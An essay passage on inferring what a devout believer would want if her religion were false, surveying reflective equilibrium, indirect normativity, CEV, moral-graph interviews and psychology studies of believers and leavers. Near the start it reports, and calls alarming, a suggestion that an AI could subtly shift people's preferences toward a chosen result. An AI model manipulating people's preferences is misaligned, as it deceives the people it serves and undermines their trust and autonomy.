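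Armstrong admits that people dislike having values imposed on them and would almost always disagree if a machine told them what they really preferred. He suggests involving them in working out the result. More alarmingly, he also suggests that if the result were known to be safe, we might want the AI to subtly shift people's preferences towards it. A reader objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less. Ruth would have a more fundamental objection than a dislike of being told what she wants, because she thinks the result rests on a falsehood.

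### Letting Ruth think it over

The one-step method records only Ruth's first reaction. Many philosophers would rather know what she thinks after she has had time to reconsider. The best-known account of how to reconsider is reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. In the wide version, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

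Suppose Ruth's firmest conviction is that nobody in her village should die alone. As a believer, she explained this by saying that God commands mercy. If there is no God, she needs another explanation, so she tries "help whoever needs it most". But following this would take her to strangers in the city and leave old Mr Hale next door by himself, which she can't accept. She then tries "look after the people near you", and sees that it would let her ignore a sister who moved abroad. After several attempts, she might settle on a principle about people who have come to rely on her. She would have learned something about what she cares about that no single reaction could have shown.

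Many of her starting judgements, however, come from the religion. If she starts by judging the treatment shameful, she may find principles to fit that judgement, perhaps about the purity of the body, and end up with consistent views that still rule it out. Rawls started only from considered judgements, which people make when they aren't upset, frightened or hoping to gain something. This might exclude a horror that Ruth learned as a frightened child. It wouldn't exclude everything the religion taught her, and it shouldn't, since her concern for Mr Hale may have come from the same sermons.

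### When the order of the arguments decides

Ruth has to consider arguments one at a time, and their order can determine where she ends up. Suppose there is no God, and she is undecided about whether to bring up her children in the congregation. One argument is that she shouldn't have them taught things she thinks are false. The other is that if they left, they would lose the festivals, the songs and forty people who would take them in if anything happened to her. On a scale where positive numbers favour staying, the argument about truth is worth −4 and the argument about belonging is worth +4. But like most people, Ruth listens less carefully once she is leaning one way, so an argument against her leaning moves her only half as far.

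| | Belonging first | Truth first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one argument | +4 | −4 |
| After both | +2 | −2 |
| After hearing both again in the same order | +4 | −4 |

Ruth keeps her children in the congregation if she hears the argument about belonging first, and takes them out if she hears the one about truth first. More reflection makes the difference larger. After a year of going over the same two arguments, she would be very confident in either case and would wonder how anyone could disagree. Checking for an overlooked argument wouldn't reveal her mistake, because she would have heard both arguments equally often whichever came first.

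The order matters here because the arguments are evenly matched. Under the same rule, an argument more than twice as strong as its rival wins whichever comes first. This is probably true of the treatment, since without religious reasons to refuse, Ruth would weigh decades with her children against some unpleasant weeks. A helper can test each wish by running the reflection in both orders. If the results differ, the helper could weigh both arguments at full strength. In this case the result is 0, so Ruth would be undecided about the congregation, and the helper should say so instead of picking an order.

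In 2012, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed removing the limits on time. His proposal is a version of indirect normativity, which means specifying goals by describing a process that would find them instead of stating them. He imagined a precise mathematical model of a person in a simple virtual environment, with as much time and computing power as she wanted. The AI's goal would be whatever utility function she eventually wrote down. Nobody has to run this process, because the AI would reason about its output without computing it, much as a mathematician can reason about a number too long to write out.

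If the helper put a model of Ruth in this environment and told her nothing, she would probably pray for guidance and then write "do God's will". So the helper would have to build in the supposition that there is no God. But Ruth would then be learning this from whoever built the room, and she would have unlimited time to wonder why she should trust them. Armstrong also worries that a person who thinks for a very long time may drift, so that her final values depend more on chance than on her starting point.

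Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that this difficulty is general. A person can be idealised by many reasonable procedures, which may give different results, and her present attitudes may not determine which one to use. She can't settle the question by asking her idealised self, because she would first need a procedure to find out what that self would say. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person may have to decide what to value, not just discover it.

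This seems right about some of Ruth's wishes but not others. She might want the treatment whether she reflects alone, with her sister or among strangers in a city. But how she would spend her Sundays could easily differ between the three. If it does, there is not yet an answer for the helper to find.

### Extrapolating everyone together

A person's religion depends partly on what the people around her do. Suppose Ruth's congregation has a hundred members, and in a godless world each would want to keep meeting on Sundays as long as at least half of the others did. If the helper extrapolates them one at a time, each answers that it depends on the rest. Extrapolating them together gives two stable results, in which either everybody comes or nobody does. Collective extrapolation also removes one of the harms of losing faith discussed earlier, because if the whole congregation stopped believing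 at the same time, nobody would shun Ruth for it.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The AI would work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wanted to be and had grown up further together. He didn't want it to extrapolate who someone would become if they made every decision alone in a padded cell. Where people's futures depend on decisions they haven't made, the AI should leave the options open, as it might with how the congregation spends its Sundays.

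The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere, which requires strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. It should also be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky decided that these rules described a pleasant world to live in and might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. CEV was supposed to be only a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

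He also considered what would happen if a holy book (his example was the fictional Pnakotic Manuscripts) really were the source of all goodness. In that case, he wrote, "you're covered", because people who knew more would recognise it. If people turned out to object to being predicted by a machine without an immortal soul, the AI would discover this too and stop. So a believer can accept CEV without supposing that her religion is false, as long as she accepts that the extrapolation would reveal whether it is true.

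Ruth could use one of CEV's own rules against her helper. CEV is meant to consider only the parts of a person that that person would want it to consider. Ruth would want it to ignore her doubts, and she would certainly not want it to consult a version of her who had lost her faith.

### The militants and the atheist

Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers looking for advice that would rescue an atheist from his errors, and could therefore rescue them from their own. He thinks they would arrive at something like CEV. They would tell the atheist to extrapolate a wiser self rather than trust his present one, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate quite far, far enough that they think everyone would accept Islam. The atheist could accept the same procedure because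 he expects it to lead to a different conclusion.

To see when this agreement would hold, suppose each side assigns a value of 100 to a future in which humankind comes to share its view, 0 to one in which the other view prevails, and 30 to fighting over who builds the AI. If each side is 90% sure that extrapolation will vindicate its view, accepting the procedure has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 for both, well above the 30 for fighting.

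But the two outcomes exclude each other, and the probabilities the two sides give them add up to 1.8. The agreement resembles a bet, which two people can both be glad to make although one of them will lose. If anyone learns the result in advance, the loser compares 0 with 30 and would rather fight.

Yudkowsky sees this danger. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or veto it. If militants were building the AI, he says, he would rather they went on imagining the triumph of Islam than discovered that everyone ends up an atheist and were tempted to meddle. He also gives a reason to doubt that such a veto is wise in general. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, with its marriages between black and white people, but their horror wouldn't have shown that the later society was worse. Even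 so, an agreement is fragile if it depends on one side not seeing the outcome.

The argument also assumes that a devout person expects a cleverer and better-informed humankind to adopt their religion. Some religions teach that faith is a gift, that cleverness hinders it or that most people go astray. Ruth might have a credence of 0.98 in her religion and still think there is only a 20% chance that such a humankind would adopt it. Accepting the procedure would then be worth 20 to her, compared with 30 for fighting. The two sides might also disagree about what "knew more" means, since the militants would count the Qur'an as knowledge and the atheist would not. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting points may lead to different final procedures, so whoever writes the starting instructions may decide the result.

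Both sides could therefore accept the procedure, but only if each is confident of winning, neither looks ahead and they agree on what counts as learning something. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether sufficiently careful projects would have anything to fight over, but thinks they could agree not to care as long as they didn't know.

This reason for accepting CEV doesn't apply to the helper's question about Ruth. She can't hope for her religion to be vindicated by a procedure that starts by supposing it false. The most the helper can offer her is equal treatment, by being just as willing to ask what an atheist would want if Ruth's religion were true.

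### Miller's objection

In an essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller says that over 80% of people are religious, and he thinks researchers who want AI to follow human values mostly ignore this. He blames their own secular outlook. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, a movement that overlaps heavily with AI safety research, 86% said they were atheist, agnostic or not religious. The researchers' usual examples of human preferences are staying alive, ordering pizza and not knocking over vases. Miller, himself an atheist, points out that a devout Buddhist might want help in escaping the illusion that preferences matter. A devout Christian or Muslim might want to reach heaven more than anything else, and an AI can't learn whether it has helped them do so, because it gets no feedback about what happens after death.

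The missing signal matters less than Miller suggests if the believer tells the AI what to do. Ruth thinks she knows how to please God, and an AI could drive her to chapel without knowing where her soul will go. But the missing signal would be a serious problem for an AI that was supposed to find better ways of reaching heaven than the ones her faith teaches.

In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry, that an AI serving religious values as they are might lock people into their present beliefs because they value faith. He suggested that if we understood what good reasoning is, an AI could encourage it, and people might then give up false beliefs on their own. Miller replied that an AI built to serve improved values would no longer be aligned with people's values, and would instead be a tool for moral enhancement or, less politely, indoctrination.

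Wei Dai distinguished encouraging people to reason well from encouraging particular opinions, such as whether to tax the rich. He called the first "metaphilosophical paternalism" and admitted that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to attempt it. Miller answered that believers have their own ideas of good reasoning and might prefer revelation to evidence.

Miller's answer applies to every method in this section. A helper who removes Ruth's factual errors, or gives her time to reflect, has already decided what counts as an error and as reflecting well. This is less objectionable for the question about Ruth than it would be for an AI acting on all humankind, because the question explicitly supposes that her religion is false, so the helper doesn't have to show that good reasoning leads away from it. But a helper who also assumes that an unbelieving Ruth would reason like a scientist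 goes beyond that supposition, because Ruth might stop believing in God and still trust tradition more than argument.

### Interviews, compromise and factual floors

Several recent proposals for AI avoid predicting what an improved person would want. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions. It asked people about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to, and turned the answers into short "values cards". GPT-4, which ran the chatbot, also wrote stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values, with links from values to wiser ones.

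One question came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. A participant replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked about the participant's own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion because she was mostly concerned about herself, but that her faith had matured since then. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs.

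She agreed, provided that the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own, because those religions were false. The chatbot explained that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, but she still said no. When the chatbot asked once more, she accepted it "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

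The card joined a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success because the process found a personal value beneath an ideological slogan. They report that 89% of participants thought their value ended up in a fair position, but this is weaker than agreeing that the winning value is wiser than their own. The participant's condition was also more than a slogan, because it followed from her belief that other religions are false, yet neither the card's title nor its instruction mentions it.

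She objected to encouraging people in a false religion. If Christianity were false, that objection would apply to encouraging Christians too, just as Ruth's wish for her children to believe the truth would count against teaching them the creed. The interview recorded a value she could share with people of other faiths, but it did not cover what would follow from her own principle if she were wrong.

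Klingefjord and colleagues prefer their method to CEV partly because people can inspect its graph. CEV, in their view, treats people as black boxes and guesses their wishes from behaviour. This isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who imagined that an AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain, though nobody could check the result. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own method, which is that the language model that writes the stories may be biased. It could write a convincing story in which Ruth loses her faith and becomes kinder, and an equally convincing one in which her brother finds faith and becomes kinder.

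Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has some hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. In their view, people with disagreements that no argument will remove can still live together because they have ways of settling conflicts. Ruth and her brother may manage a family lunch by letting her say grace while he looks at his plate. This is a good reason not to make peace depend on everyone's extrapolated wishes agreeing, but a helper can't use compromise to work out what Ruth herself would want if there were no God.

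Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, discuss the helper's question almost directly. They say that asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false improves on ordinary feedback, but only partly, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers and accuracy still depends on what people prefer. They would instead hold an AI to a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to people's values above that. The AI would correct errors without predicting where the correction would lead.

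This would help Ruth with some errors. An accurate AI would tell her how often the treatment works and whether scholars think a word in her scripture is mistranslated. But Kazeev and Phan want to measure accuracy with tests such as forecasting scores, and no forecast will show whether God exists. So the AI could correct many beliefs around her religion without addressing its central claim. Kazeev and Phan also forbid an AI to deceive people, even for their own good. This rules out having the minister pretend that God has lifted the ban, which an ideal adviser might have liked. The AI may still choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor would.

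Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, but think each person should decide what flourishing means. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Ruth might authorise an AI to remind her to pray and to tell her the truth about her illness, but forbid it to mention what she would want if there were no God. That instruction would still be her own, even though she could lose decades of life because of it if her religion is false.

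## Evidence from believers' answers and from people who left

Any prediction about what Ruth would want could be wrong, so it helps to compare it with what real people have said and done. Psychologists have asked believers which acts would still be wrong if God had made no rule against them, and other researchers have studied people who left their religion. But the believers still believed in God when they answered, and many of those who left were probably never as devout as Ruth, so the helper has to be careful about what to infer from each group.

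### If God had made no rule

In *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality* (1993), the psychologists Nucci and Turiel studied 224 children from four religious communities. They asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral rules and seven other religious rules. For each rule, the children said whether religious authorities could change it, whether it applied to people outside the religion, and whether the act was wrong only because of what God had said. They asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children whether a command from God could make a harmful act right. They then repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children.

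Nucci discussed the interviews in a 2001 book, which Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, examines critically. When the example was stealing, the main questions went roughly like this:

- Would it be right for religious authorities to drop the rules about stealing?
- If another religion has no rule about stealing, is it wrong for its members to steal?
- If God and scripture had said nothing about stealing, would it be wrong for you to steal?
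- If God had said that you should steal, would it be right?

Over 90% of the children thought moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. When asked why, many cited the harm or injustice of the act itself. These reasons made up 40% of the Mennonite children's justifications and 75% of the Jewish children's. Kunzman points out that many justifications were of other kinds, and that children who mentioned harm often mentioned God's law as well.

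Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, insisted that stealing was wrong for everybody because God had forbidden it. The interviewer asked whether stealing would be okay if God hadn't said anything about it, and Sam said no.

Nucci and Turiel found, however, that the children didn't extend other religious rules, such as rules of worship, to outsiders. The children thought that whether breaking these rules was wrong depended on what God had said, but that religious authorities couldn't change some of them. Ruth may think of the ban on the treatment as a rule that God could lift but her minister couldn't.

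A later Yeshiva University dissertation, *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), reports a similar pattern among 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents. Most thought typical moral rules would hold without God's word, while typical non-moral rules depended on it.

These answers fit the way we sorted Ruth's wishes. We judged that her wish to refuse the treatment depended on her religion, her wish to tithe partly depended on it, and her wish to care for the sick mostly didn't.

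The questions come from a test that Turiel developed to distinguish moral rules from conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, if a child says it is wrong to push someone off a swing, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong at a school with no rule against it. Most children say that pushing would still be wrong but that things like wearing pyjamas to school would not, and they usually make this distinction by the age of four. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the test really identifies moral judgements. The helper doesn't need to settle that dispute, because what matters for Ruth is whether she thinks something would still be wrong without God's command, whatever she calls that kind of wrongness.

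### A silent God and a cruel one

None of the four questions supposes that there is no God. In the third, God exists but hasn't said anything about stealing, which is close to our second reading of "her religion is false", in which God never revealed anything to Ruth's faith. A child could easily think that a silent God would still hate to see one person rob another. So the interviews are better evidence of what believers would think if God had revealed nothing than of what they would think if there were no God.

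Kunzman distinguishes two ways morality could be independent of religion. It is strongly independent if religious beliefs are irrelevant to it. It is weakly independent if people have other sources of moral knowledge but religion also contributes, sometimes critically. He compares religion's contribution to that of mathematics in science, which is often essential but never enough. He thinks the answers about a silent God establish only weak independence, because they don't show what a child would do if God clearly commanded something that seemed wrong to her.

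The question about God commanding theft or murder does create that conflict, and the children found it much harder. Cathy, 10, said stealing was wrong because it hurts people but would be all right if God said so. Faith, 17, treated God as a higher authority than her own judgement but was uncomfortable with a God who would command killing. Asked whether killing would be all right if God were that kind of God, she said, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know."

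Kunzman thinks the question is incoherent. Christians, Jews and Muslims generally hold that God is good by definition, so a child who imagines God commanding murder is imagining that her God doesn't exist. The helper does want Faith to imagine that, but this question also made her imagine a world ruled by something powerful and cruel. Someone might obey such a being out of fear, or resist it, and neither response would show how she would live in a world with no God.

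Her reply is still useful. Much of what she thought about right and wrong depended on God's goodness, and she didn't pretend to know what would be left without it. A helper who asks Ruth to suppose that her religion is false should be ready to record "I don't know" as her answer.

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by asking what God could do. In Reinecke and Heiphetz Solomon's *Children deny that God could change morality*, children aged four to nine considered whether God could change widely shared moral principles, controversial moral claims and physical facts, such as fire being hotter than snow. DW's *Can God change how kids understand right and wrong?* (2024) reports that about 130 children took part, all in the United States, and gives stamping on another child's foot as an example. Older children were more confident than younger ones that God could change the physical facts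 and the controversial moral claims. But children of every age in the study denied that God could change the widely shared principles.

Adults seem to have similar intuitions. In *People's (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, Reinecke and Horne report that people think a basic moral wrong, such as killing someone just for fun, could never become right. They also note that many people believe morality depends on God.

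Those two beliefs can be consistent. Suppose that kindness is good because it resembles God, and that God can't help being kind. Then God can't make cruelty right, but if there were no God, kindness would have nothing to resemble. A four-year-old is unlikely to have this theory in mind, but Ruth might. If she does, her certainty that God could never make it right to abandon the sick doesn't tell us what she would think about abandoning them if there were no God.

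### Rules for one's own people

Believers don't always expect outsiders to keep their rules. In *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018) studied 100 Hindu and Muslim children in India, aged 9 to 15, from a school with pupils of both religions and a school with Hindu pupils. In an example from Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance*, a Muslim called Masood eats beef, which Hindu norms forbid. Most of the children said this was okay because he wasn't a Hindu.

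The children more often thought it wrong for Hindus to break Hindu norms than Muslim ones, and the reverse for Muslims. But they thought it wrong for members of either religion to harm people. In an interview with UC Santa Cruz (2018), Dahl said the children preferred their own religion but that he found no evidence of them rejecting the other religion's norms.

A Hindu child who thinks it is all right for Masood to eat beef might avoid it herself because she thinks the gods ask this of Hindus, or because it is something her family does, much as another family might always eat together on Fridays. Her judgement of Masood is compatible with either reason. If her religion were false, she would lose the first reason but could keep the second.

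The same goes for questions about the sect across the river, which we have used several times to find out what Ruth thinks. If she says its members should follow their own rules, she might mean only that people should keep their promises to their congregation. The helper should explicitly ask her to assume that the sect is mistaken about God.

Adults of different religions also disagree about which rules are moral ones. In *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021) asked people whether they agreed with each norm on a list, and then whether that judgement was a moral one. They first tried this on 690 philosophers and 199 other people in the United States. In the comparison of religious groups, Mormons and Muslims treated their religious norms as moral, but Jewish participants did not. Hindu participants didn't seem to distinguish moral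 from non-moral norms in the same way.

So the helper can't assume that Ruth sees the ban as a mere rule of worship just because Jewish or Mennonite children might have. Even if Ruth calls it a moral rule, she may think it is moral only because God made it. *Moral and religious convictions* describes the hypothesis that religious beliefs depend on authority much more than moral beliefs do. If religious authorities announced that eating pork was fine, many of their followers would probably come to agree, whereas someone who thought eating meat was immoral wouldn't care what any authority said. The dispensation question we asked Ruth earlier tests whether her view depends on authority, one rule at a time.

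### Adults who think morality comes from God

Some adults believe that an act is right or wrong because of what God commands, a view philosophers call divine command theory. In *Lean not on your own understanding*, Piazza and Landy (2013) developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure how strongly people hold this view. They gave it to 290 American adults, who rated statements such as "Acts that are immoral are immoral because God forbids them" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

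The participants also judged whether each of 14 acts, including lying, stealing and killing, was never permissible, permissible if it did more good than bad, or obligatory if it did more good than bad. People who based morality on God's authority were more likely to say "never". The correlation between basing morality on God's authority and accepting acts that did more good than bad was −0.48, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. After Piazza and Landy accounted for belief in divine authority, how religious people were in other respects no longer predicted their answers.

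This helps predict what Ruth will do now. If she scored 9 on every item, it would be no surprise if she refused a treatment that would do her a great deal of good. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to suppose that God had given no commands. Their sample was 22% atheist and 15% agnostic, but the atheists' answers don't show what the believers would say without their religion, because the atheists had different upbringings and perhaps different temperaments.

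A few of the items come closer to the helper's question. One was "Without God, humans still have a way to distinguish right from wrong", which Piazza and Landy scored in reverse. They calculated how closely each of the 20 items matched the attitude they shared, with 1 as the maximum. "What is morally good and right is what God says is good and right" scored 0.931, but the item about humans without God scored only 0.517. So people's views about whether God decides what is right were a less reliable guide to whether they thought humans could tell right from wrong without him. The wording may explain part of the gap, because people often answer reversed items less consistently.

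What someone would think was right can also differ from what she would want. Two women might both believe that nothing would be wrong in a world without God. One would then feel free to ignore her sick neighbours, while the other would keep visiting hers because she is fond of them, but would stop calling it a duty. They could still give identical answers to all 20 items.

### What believers think God wants

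Ruth's strongest wish is to do what God wants, but on many questions her faith gives no instruction, so she has to judge for herself what that is. In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs*, Epley, Converse, Delbosc and colleagues (2009) asked believers for their own views on social and ethical issues, and for their estimates of God's views and other people's. The topics included abortion, same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the Iraq war, according to *I Like It So God Would Like It Too* (2010), a Mockingbird blog post about the research.

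In four studies, people's own views matched their estimates of God's views more closely than their estimates of other people's. Because believers might simply adopt the views they think God holds, Epley and colleagues also tried changing people's own views to see whether their estimates changed too. According to Mockingbird, they gave participants persuasive arguments for or against affirmative action. Those who read arguments in favour became more likely to say that God favoured it. Changing people's views had a less consistent effect on what they thought other people believed.

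In a final study, brain imaging showed that thinking about God's beliefs activated areas associated with thinking about oneself more than thinking about another person's beliefs did. The University of Chicago's *Study* quotes the researchers, who suggest that, unlike a compass, which points north whichever way a person is facing, inferences about God's beliefs may point people further in the direction they already face. *The faces of God in America* quotes the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who had a similar idea. He thought that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses.

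But we should expect some of this from a reasonable believer. Ruth thinks God knows everything, so if an argument convinces her that a policy is just, she should conclude that God thinks so too. She has no similar reason to conclude that the argument has convinced her neighbour, who may never have heard it. So if her estimate of God's view shifts more than her estimate of her neighbour's, that needn't be a sign of vanity.

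The experiments measured what people thought God believed, not how much they wanted to obey him, so they also don't show that Ruth's wish to do God's will is secretly a wish to get her own way. A man choosing a birthday present for his wife may be too quick to assume that she shares his taste, but he can still sincerely want to please her. If he found out that she hated the colour, he would take the present back. As before, the test for Ruth is whether she would change course if she discovered that God wanted something different.

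The results could also help the helper learn what Ruth values apart from obedience, which she may never have worked out herself. If she partly uses those values to judge what God wants, her opinions about his will are evidence of them. Suppose her congregation inherits some money, and scripture has no advice on how to spend it. If she feels sure that God would want it spent on a nurse rather than on repairing the chapel roof, she herself probably cares more about the nurse.

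This method is much less useful where Ruth's faith has a definite rule. She would be relieved if God lifted the ban on the treatment, so she is hardly reading her own wishes into it. According to the University of Chicago's account, people who are unsure of their own beliefs may also take guidance from what they presume God believes. If Ruth is unsure, her view of what God believes might come from a sermon and tell the helper little about her.

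### What leavers keep

People who left a religion have actually stopped holding it, so they don't have to imagine doing so. In the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24, about 35% of American adults no longer identified with the religion of their childhood. This includes people who moved to another religion, whose answers fit our third reading of "false" better than our first. It also includes people who were barely religious as children, such as those who were christened but then went to church only for an annual carol service.

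The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues have looked for what they call religious residue, the tendency of people who leave a religion to keep thinking or behaving as religious people do. In 2021, they published comparisons of religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Former believers generally fell between the other two groups, and they were still fairly likely to do things like volunteering. In separate work on moral values that year, the researchers reported that the residue fades over time.

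If this applied to Ruth, she would probably keep some of her wish to help people and slowly lose the rest. But leavers could score between believers and people who were never religious even if leaving hadn't changed them. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10 for helping others, believers who stay score 8, people who were never religious score 4 and leavers score 6. The leavers may once have scored 8 and lost 2 points, or they may always have been less involved than the people who stayed and scored 6 all along. To find out, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they leave.

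Heinz Streib, a psychologist of religion, and his colleagues interviewed people in Germany and the United States who had left their religion for a book published in 2009, and interviewed some of them again about a decade later. They found that leavers tended to score higher than people who stayed on openness to experience, the trait of enjoying new ideas and unfamiliar things. A leaver who now spends her Sundays trying new hobbies may already have been open to new things when she sang in the choir. If Ruth isn't, the way this leaver spends her Sundays is poor evidence of how Ruth would want to spend hers if she left.

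Leaving also takes time. Knott (2024), in *Can a case be made for "unlearning" in the study of religions?*, draws on existing research and on leavers' own accounts, including those of former Muslims and a former Jehovah's Witness. She starts from a model in organisational research of how companies respond when they have to give up old routines. Something triggers doubt, and people then question the routine, let go of it and experiment with new ones. Leavers broadly fit this model but go back and forth between the stages. Even those who chose to leave often struggle to move on, and some feel powerless or coerced by others.

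Knott suggests that a person may have to unlearn beliefs, practices, membership of a community and a sense of who she is. These can change at different times. A woman might stop attending services six months after she stops believing, and still catch herself saying grace five years later. If a researcher asks whether she has kept her religious habits, the answer depends on the year and on which habit the researcher means.

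Knott also points out that leaving typically involves cutting ties, moving house and giving up positions of trust. So a man who has stopped visiting the sick with his old congregation may still want to, but no longer be on the rota.

### Why leavers aren't a sample of the devout

Suppose that a survey asks leavers whether they still want to give regularly to charity. Of these leavers, 20% were once as devout as Ruth, and 60% of that group have kept the wish. Of the remaining 80%, who were never so devout, only 30% have. The survey's overall figure is:

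0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36

Most of the leavers who closely resemble Ruth kept the wish to give, but the overall figure of 36% could lead a helper to conclude that she would probably lose it. If another survey included more leavers like her, so that half had been devout, its overall figure would be 45%, even though people with the same background were just as likely to keep the wish.

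The obvious remedy is to look only at leavers who used to be devout. This requires a good measure of how devout they were, preferably from before they left, because someone who has been out of a religion for twenty years may wrongly remember herself as a fanatic, or as someone who never really believed.

There would still be a problem, because most devout people don't leave, and the ones who do may be unusual. Imagine 1,000 believers who are all as devout as Ruth. Over ten years, 50 of them leave, and 30 of those 50 keep the wish to give. We want to know how many of the original 1,000 would keep it if they all came to think their religion was false, but we have no answers from the 950 who stayed. The number could be anywhere from 30 (3%), if none of those 950 would keep the wish, to 980 (98%), if all of them would.

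Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. To generalize from the 50 leavers to the other 950, we have to assume that the two groups are alike in whatever affects the wish. That assumption is more believable for some wishes than for others. Wanting to see one's children grow up probably has little to do with who leaves a religion, but a love of ritual may have a lot to do with it, because people who are bored in chapel have one less reason to stay. Leavers' answers may therefore make chapel look easier to give up than it would be for Ruth.

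### When the values changed first

Some people leave a religion because they have already stopped wanting what it asks of them. Suppose a father gives to his congregation for years, and then its elders tell him to cut contact with his gay son. He refuses, stops giving, and over the next year comes to doubt that God exists. A survey would record that he lost his faith and no longer wants to support the congregation. But losing his faith didn't cause the change, because he had stopped wanting to give while he still believed.

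We can correct for this if we know whether people lost the wish to give before or after they stopped believing. Take 100 leavers, of whom 36 still want to give and 64 don't. Suppose 25 of those 64 lost the wish before they stopped believing. Then only 75 people still had the wish when they stopped believing, and 36 of them (48%) kept it. The uncorrected figure of 36% makes the wish look more dependent on the religion than it was.

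The opposite mistake is also possible. A believer may take up a cause, find that it conflicts with her faith, and leave because of it. If she is still campaigning for it ten years later, that isn't evidence that believers' wishes generally survive a loss of faith, because the wish that survived was her reason for leaving.

Interviews are only a partial solution, since people remember their reasons imperfectly and like them to make a good story. A leaver may say that he reasoned his way out, when he had quarrelled with the minister first and read the books afterwards. Studies that interview people while they still believe, and regularly afterwards, can at least show which change came first. Even so, the father's case would differ from that of Ruth, who has no quarrel with anybody.

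### Asking Ruth to predict herself

If leavers are too different from Ruth, the helper could ask her to predict how she would react to losing her faith, though people often predict such reactions poorly. In 1998, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked university teachers how they would feel in the years after being denied tenure. The teachers predicted much more unhappiness than those who had actually been denied tenure reported. Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people overlook how well they come to terms with bad news.

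If Ruth says she wouldn't want to live without God, she may be correctly predicting how she would feel in the first month but not in the tenth year. The helper still shouldn't dismiss her answer, because losing God may be much worse than missing a promotion, particularly for someone who has talked to him every evening since she was small.

Researchers have also asked believers to predict changes in their own faith. In one study in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, participants imagined that their mother or another loved one suddenly had thyroid cancer, then predicted how their beliefs and praying would change depending on whether their prayers succeeded. Earlier studies in the paper asked about imaginary fellow believers, but the researchers changed the wording because people may think their own faith is more resilient than other people's.

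These are predictions about an imaginary illness, and we can't tell from them how accurate they are. They are also about faith and prayer, and someone could correctly predict that she would stop praying without knowing what she would want instead. A real diagnosis might affect people in ways they don't imagine while filling in a questionnaire. Batson's study of schoolgirls suggested that some people respond to evidence against their religion by believing in it more firmly.

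### Asking a machine to predict her

The helper could also give a language model a long interview with Ruth and ask it to answer as she would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 Americans, using a two-hour interview with each. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as each person. It matched people's answers about 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

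If Ruth gave the same answer on both occasions to 80% of the questions, a model at that level would agree with her on about 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of them, not 85%. It might do much worse on the few questions the helper cares about.

A 2025 project by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues had less encouraging results. They built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to a long series of questions, then tested the twins in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's responses and its human's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no better than chance. The more capable models of 2026 may do better, but they would still need a source of information about Ruth.

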